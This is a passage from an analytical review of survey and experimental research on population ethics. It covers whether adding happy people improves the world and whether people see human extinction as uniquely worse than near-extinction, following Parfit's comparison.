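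Spears also asked participants to choose between a smaller, richer population and a larger, poorer one, and they gave weight to both size and average income. He concluded that many of them, though not all, could consider a larger population living good lives strictly better if average well-being fell little or not at all.

### Adding people or comparing populations

That condition about the average matters because a happy newcomer may still be less happy than everyone else. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of their members' happiness, so adding anyone whose happiness is above zero improves a population. Averagism ranks populations by their members' average happiness, so adding a moderately happy person to a very happy population makes it worse.

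Study 2 could not distinguish between the theories, since adding a person at +100 to a world of neutral people raises both the total and the average. Averagism might explain why respondents saw a larger improvement when the happy person was added to an empty world, where that person alone sets the average. But it does not easily explain why they still saw an improvement in a world of 10 billion, where one person hardly changes the average.

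In Study 3d, Caviola and colleagues therefore made the theories conflict. Half of the 482 respondents compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with one of 2,000, where 1,000 were at +100 and the rest at a lower but still positive level. These respondents had accepted beforehand that every life above zero is worth living. To set inequality aside, Caviola and colleagues also told them that the two groups lived so far apart that they would never meet. Respondents then rated which civilisation it would be better to bring into existence, from 1 for the smaller to 7 for the larger.

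When the additional people were at +10, respondents told to follow their gut reaction gave an average rating of 2.71, a clear preference for leaving them out. Yet when the same respondents were asked in general terms about new people who are happy but less so than the current average, they tended to call their existence good, with an average answer of 4.85, where 4 meant neither good nor bad. About 27 per cent of respondents favoured the smaller civilisation across the three comparisons but answered the general question in favour of the new people.

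The same reversal occurred with unhappy people. Respondents said it was bad for unhappy people to come into existence, even if they were less unhappy than the average. But respondents tended to prefer a civilisation with 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90 to one with only the 1,000 at −100, because the larger civilisation had the better average. Hardly anyone who considered the added lives one at a time could think them an improvement. This is the best evidence for the proposal that people judge additions and whole populations differently. However, respondents were not told that the first 1,000 people were the same in both civilisations, so they may not have seen that the only difference was the additional 1,000.

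The researchers told half of the respondents to answer quickly and the other half to think long and hard. For happy populations, the average across the three comparisons was 3.33 with quick answers and 3.91, close to the midpoint, with reflection. Reflection made people more willing to count additional happy lives, as Spears's theory about the asymmetry would predict. But the researchers also warned the reflection group not to follow their gut reaction "blindly", which may have hinted that the first answer was wrong. Also, reflection weakened the focus on averages, which is a different view from the asymmetry.

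### Do the answers mean anything?

The Unjournal's second reviewer, an anonymous experimental economist, doubted that respondents were expressing moral views. The reviewer argued that nobody has experience of choosing between populations, and that a questionnaire that relies on a happiness scale may force people to think in utilitarian terms. Reinstein quotes the reviewer's evidence from Study 3b, in which the two populations had equal total happiness. Fewer than half of the respondents recognised this, and only about a third or fewer could calculate the totals.

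This is a strong objection to interpreting anyone's answers as totalist, since people who cannot work out a total are unlikely to be maximising it. It is a weaker objection to Study 2, which involved no arithmetic. In Study 2b respondents could also say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know the answer, and under 2 per cent did. If respondents had answered at random, they would not have consistently rated the happy person above the midpoint and the unhappy person below it.

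The reviewer also objected to using averages to say what "people believe", because an average of conflicting moral views may be a view that nobody holds. The large group in Study 1c who answered 50 or 51 per cent illustrates the problem. Bruers liked the paper better, but had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. He expected their answers to change if, for instance, they were offered a third population or learned what a principle implies in other cases.

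Reinstein called for replications in other countries and reported that searches had found no direct follow-up, but a British experiment addressed a related question. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, gave 115 adults a budget to spend on the health of two groups. In 12 of the 22 rounds, the second group did not yet exist, and participants decided whether to create it. Any money they then spent on the new group left less for the existing one. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026).

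Only six of the 115 participants never created the second group, while 19 always did and the rest did in some rounds. A participant who was neutral about creating people would have had no reason to create it, because doing so left the existing group worse off. Participants created the second group more often when the newcomers would gain a lot of health from each unit of the budget. Allanson and Robson also fitted a mathematical model to the choices of 79 participants. About 54 per cent of these behaved as if adding a person was an improvement only if that person's health reached some minimum level.

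The experiment provides stronger evidence against neutrality than a rating scale does, because creating people meant giving something up. But participants had just spent ten rounds dividing money between two existing groups, which may have encouraged them to treat the second group as having a claim even before it existed. The experiment also cannot test the asymmetry, because it never compared creating happy people with creating equally miserable ones.

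## Surveys comparing extinction with near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the two wars was greater. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the people killed may be a tiny part of what would be lost in extinction.

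Schubert and colleagues tested his prediction with a slightly different question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations that might affect the answers, and they did not say what caused the catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent, to make humanity's recovery more believable. Respondents first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put "no catastrophe" first and extinction last then said which difference in badness was greater.

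In a world of 8 billion people, the 80 per cent catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills another 1.6 billion. If every death counts equally, the first difference is larger than the second by 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who is sure the survivors would recover should therefore call extinction uniquely bad only if losing humanity's future is worse than 4.8 billion deaths. With Parfit's 99 per cent, that gap would be 7.84 billion deaths, so changing the figure to 80 per cent made it easier to agree with him.

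Doubts about recovery make it harder again. Let *F* be the badness of losing the future, measured in billions of deaths, and let *p* be the chance that the survivors of the 80 per cent catastrophe never recover. If a risk of losing the future counts in proportion to its probability, then:

- first difference = 6.4 + *pF*
- second difference = 1.6 + (1 − *p*)*F*

The second difference is greater only if (1 − 2*p*)*F* is more than 4.8. If the survivors have a one in four chance of failing, *F* must exceed 9.6 billion deaths. If their chance of failing is one half or more, the first difference is greater no matter how valuable the future is. A respondent could therefore share all of Parfit's values and still give the opposite answer because she is pessimistic about the survivors' chances.

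### Which difference people find greater

Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. About a fifth of each sample, chosen at random, saw the plain version, and the others saw one of four variations:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophe leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
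- **Long-term prompt:** the outcomes are the plain ones, but the researchers ask respondents to remember the long-term consequences, and add that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future.
- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it lives for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

The researchers also gave the plain and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They recruited the second group through social media and the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

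| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term prompt | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not asked | not asked |
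| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they answer the plain question. But the majority reverses in the utopia version.

These shares exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including 17 per cent of those who saw the plain version in Britain. In a talk on the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into such answers, since online surveys always produce some that are hard to understand. But some may have been sincere. A person who expects the survivors to lead terrible lives might well consider extinction better than near-extinction. If we include everyone who was left out and assume that none of them found extinction uniquely bad, the British shares fall to 19 per cent for the plain version and 67 per cent for the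 utopia version, but the reversal remains.

The Oxford figures are less reliable. The ranking question excluded 34 of the 99 students who saw the plain version but only 15 of the 97 who saw the utopia version, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the version they read. With all students included, the figures are 24 per cent for the plain version and 65 per cent for the utopia version.

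Several of the chi-square values that Schubert and colleagues print for Britain do not match their own counts. A chi-square value measures how far two groups' answers differ from what we would expect if the wording made no difference. They print 30.3 for the comparison between the utopia and plain versions, but the counts give about 119. For zebras they print 8.82, which is the American value, while the British counts give about 20. The correct values are higher, so the conclusions stand.

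Sterilisation in the American sample was the only variation without a statistically significant effect (p = 0.059). That p-value includes a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious. Without the correction, the same counts give a p-value of about 0.04. The American result is therefore weak evidence of the effect found in Britain, and it is not evidence that Americans and Britons differ.

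### Do people overlook the future?

Schubert and colleagues think that people faced with Parfit's question focus by default on the immediate harm. In their view, respondents feel strongly for the victims, most of whom would die even in the smaller catastrophe, and neglect what would happen in the centuries afterwards.

The zebra version was meant to weaken people's feeling for the victims, and more people did find extinction uniquely bad. But either of two other factors could raise that share without any change in how much people feel for the victims. Some respondents may fear that human survivors would starve or fight over what was left, but not worry about this with zebras, which would only need to breed. Many people also value a species as part of nature, whatever they think about the happiness of future zebras.

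Sterilisation is a more direct test, because nobody dies. If deaths were the main reason for choosing the first difference, most people should have switched, but 53 per cent of the British respondents and 71 per cent of the Americans still chose it. Some may have been thinking of the distress of people who want children and cannot have them, because the first difference adds four times as many sterile people as the second. Others may have cared about the children themselves. Making 80 per cent of people sterile prevents most of the next generation from being born, so someone who values those births but looks only one generation ahead will also find the first difference greater. We cannot tell from the answers which of these reasons respondents had.

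The long-term prompt roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, as we would expect if many people had overlooked the future. However, the researchers reminded respondents of considerations on only one side, and some respondents may have taken this as a hint about the right answer. A version that reminded people of the victims' suffering would have been a useful check. When someone at the talk suggested one, Schubert said the team had not considered it.

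The prompt may also have changed what people expected to happen. Schubert said that it added no real information and only highlighted inferences that respondents could have made themselves. But it gave anyone who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people a reason to think otherwise, and a lower *p* in the formula above can change the answer even for someone who was already thinking about the future. Neglect is only part of the explanation, because half of the British respondents and about 60 per cent of the Americans chose the first difference right after reading the reminder.

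The utopia version raised the share by about 27 percentage points more than the prompt did, in both countries. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care about the quality of the future. They probably do, but the researchers changed several things at once. They made recovery certain rather than possible, as it was in the prompt, described a future better "in every conceivable way", and added, in the extinction outcome alone, that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Schubert called this a very strong manipulation and doubted that quite as many people would find extinction uniquely bad with a weaker one. To learn how much of the rise comes from happiness, researchers would need to test a happy future without mentioning culture, and a certain recovery followed by an ordinary future.

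Without prompting, people expect a future roughly as good as the present rather than a utopia. In Study 1, an earlier survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked how good the future would be if humanity survived. The average answer was 4.48, on a scale where 4 meant about as good as the present and 7 much better. Schubert mentioned another preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present. In Study 1, respondents who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction to be worse. The correlation was 0.51, the strongest the researchers report between the badness of extinction and any other answer.

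Many people who choose the first difference may therefore have thought about the future and expected little from it. The respondents in the previous section who wanted three happy people for every unhappy one before calling a world worth having could easily think that a future like the present has little value. Schubert found this pessimism encouraging, since it should be easier to inform people about the future than to change a deep moral conviction.

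### Careful thinking and committed people

In both national samples, people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The link is small. Each extra correct sum multiplied the odds by about 1.16 in Britain and 1.23 in the United States, so a person with an even chance of giving that answer would move to 54 or 55 per cent. (Schubert and colleagues print 1.6 for Britain, but their own coefficient of 0.15 gives 1.16.)

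They call the finding suggestive and ask for more research. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, goes further, saying that people do not share Parfit's view until "they are forced to go beyond their gut feeling". The experiments don't show that, because nobody made respondents think longer or do the sums first. The link may come from some other difference, such as people's expectations about the future.

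The answers from people devoted to reducing existential risk are open to a similar problem. Schubert and colleagues take them as support for the question's validity, since people who act to prevent extinction also find it uniquely bad. They suggest that this judgement may be a key motive. But Parfit's argument is well known in the groups these people came from, so they may have joined because they already held the judgement, or they may have learned it after joining. Only 28 of them answered the plain version of the question, so the exact share who find extinction uniquely bad is also uncertain, although it is clearly far higher than among the general public.

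### How bad people think extinction is

A person can deny that extinction is uniquely bad and still think it an enormous loss. Suppose she expects the survivors of near-extinction to recover and considers the loss of humanity's future as bad as the deaths of 4 billion people, half of humanity. Her first difference is 6.4 billion and her second is 5.6 billion, so Schubert and colleagues would count her as not finding extinction uniquely bad. Their question measures only which difference is greater, so it cannot distinguish her from someone who thinks the future is worthless.

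When researchers ask directly, most people say extinction would be bad. In Study 1, 143 of the 183 respondents (78 per cent) chose "bad" over "not bad", the only other answer. They also felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (an average of 6.01 out of 7) and tended to agree that we have a moral obligation to do so (5.69).

The share was lower in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, at 66 to 70 per cent, but these offered three answers. Between 21 and 27 per cent chose "neither good nor bad", and between 7 and 9 per cent said extinction would be good. Some of those who chose the middle answer might have said "bad" if given only two options. The American averages on seven-point scales were almost the same in the two projects, at 5.61 and 5.56, so the lower share does not suggest that opinion has changed.

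Coleman and colleagues also asked whether it matters how extinction happens. Most respondents had been picturing a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, and they thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one. On average they still considered extinction bad without any suffering, but they may have been objecting to everyone's death, which a painless extinction could still involve.

How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. In Study 1, respondents rated funding work to reduce the risk as more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care. The average rating was 5.43, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. But when Coleman and colleagues had 251 Americans rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This fits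 Schubert and colleagues' remark that lay views on extinction may be "relatively unstable", partly because most people have never thought much about it.

Nobody outside the original team appears to have published a replication of Parfit's comparison. Coleman and colleagues left the comparison with smaller catastrophes to future work. Better samples may come from the Oregon Research Institute, which plans nationally representative surveys on human extinction and the disasters that might cause it as part of *The End of the World*, a project that runs until April 2028.

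### What the answers say about the asymmetry

Most respondents to the plain version gave the answer that the argument from the asymmetry supports, but this doesn't show that they accept the asymmetry, since pessimism about the future or about the survivors leads to the same answer. Agreeing with Parfit doesn't show that a respondent rejects it either, because Parfit named two groups who would share his view. Classical utilitarians would share it because extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. The other group, who could consistently hold the strict asymmetry, see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie in the future.

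The utopia result is compatible with the asymmetry. People changed their answers when they heard that future lives would be happy, but they also heard that nobody would be depressed or sad. On the strict asymmetry, the misery of future people counts against humanity's survival, and the utopia version removes most of it. Someone who gives no weight to future happiness but values human culture would therefore have more reason to regret extinction in that version.

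Schubert and colleagues directly link the two questions in only one item, in Study 1. Respondents rated whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"). The average was 4.45, which the researchers describe as close to the midpoint. But someone who thinks a happy newcomer makes the world neither better nor worse should answer 1 on this scale, whereas the midpoint meant "equally good" in the ratings of added people. The average is therefore further from neutrality than its closeness to the midpoint suggests.

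People who gave higher ratings on this item were also more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22, so answers to one question account for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers to the other. Optimism may explain part of this weak link, because optimists judged extinction to be worse and may also find it easier to imagine a new person improving the world. The correlation also concerns how bad people find extinction, not whether they think the second difference is greater than the first.

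Ordinary people also seem to value more than total happiness. In a first study for the conference poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a longer human future with fewer people alive at a time, such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. They interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue, beyond any concern for welfare.
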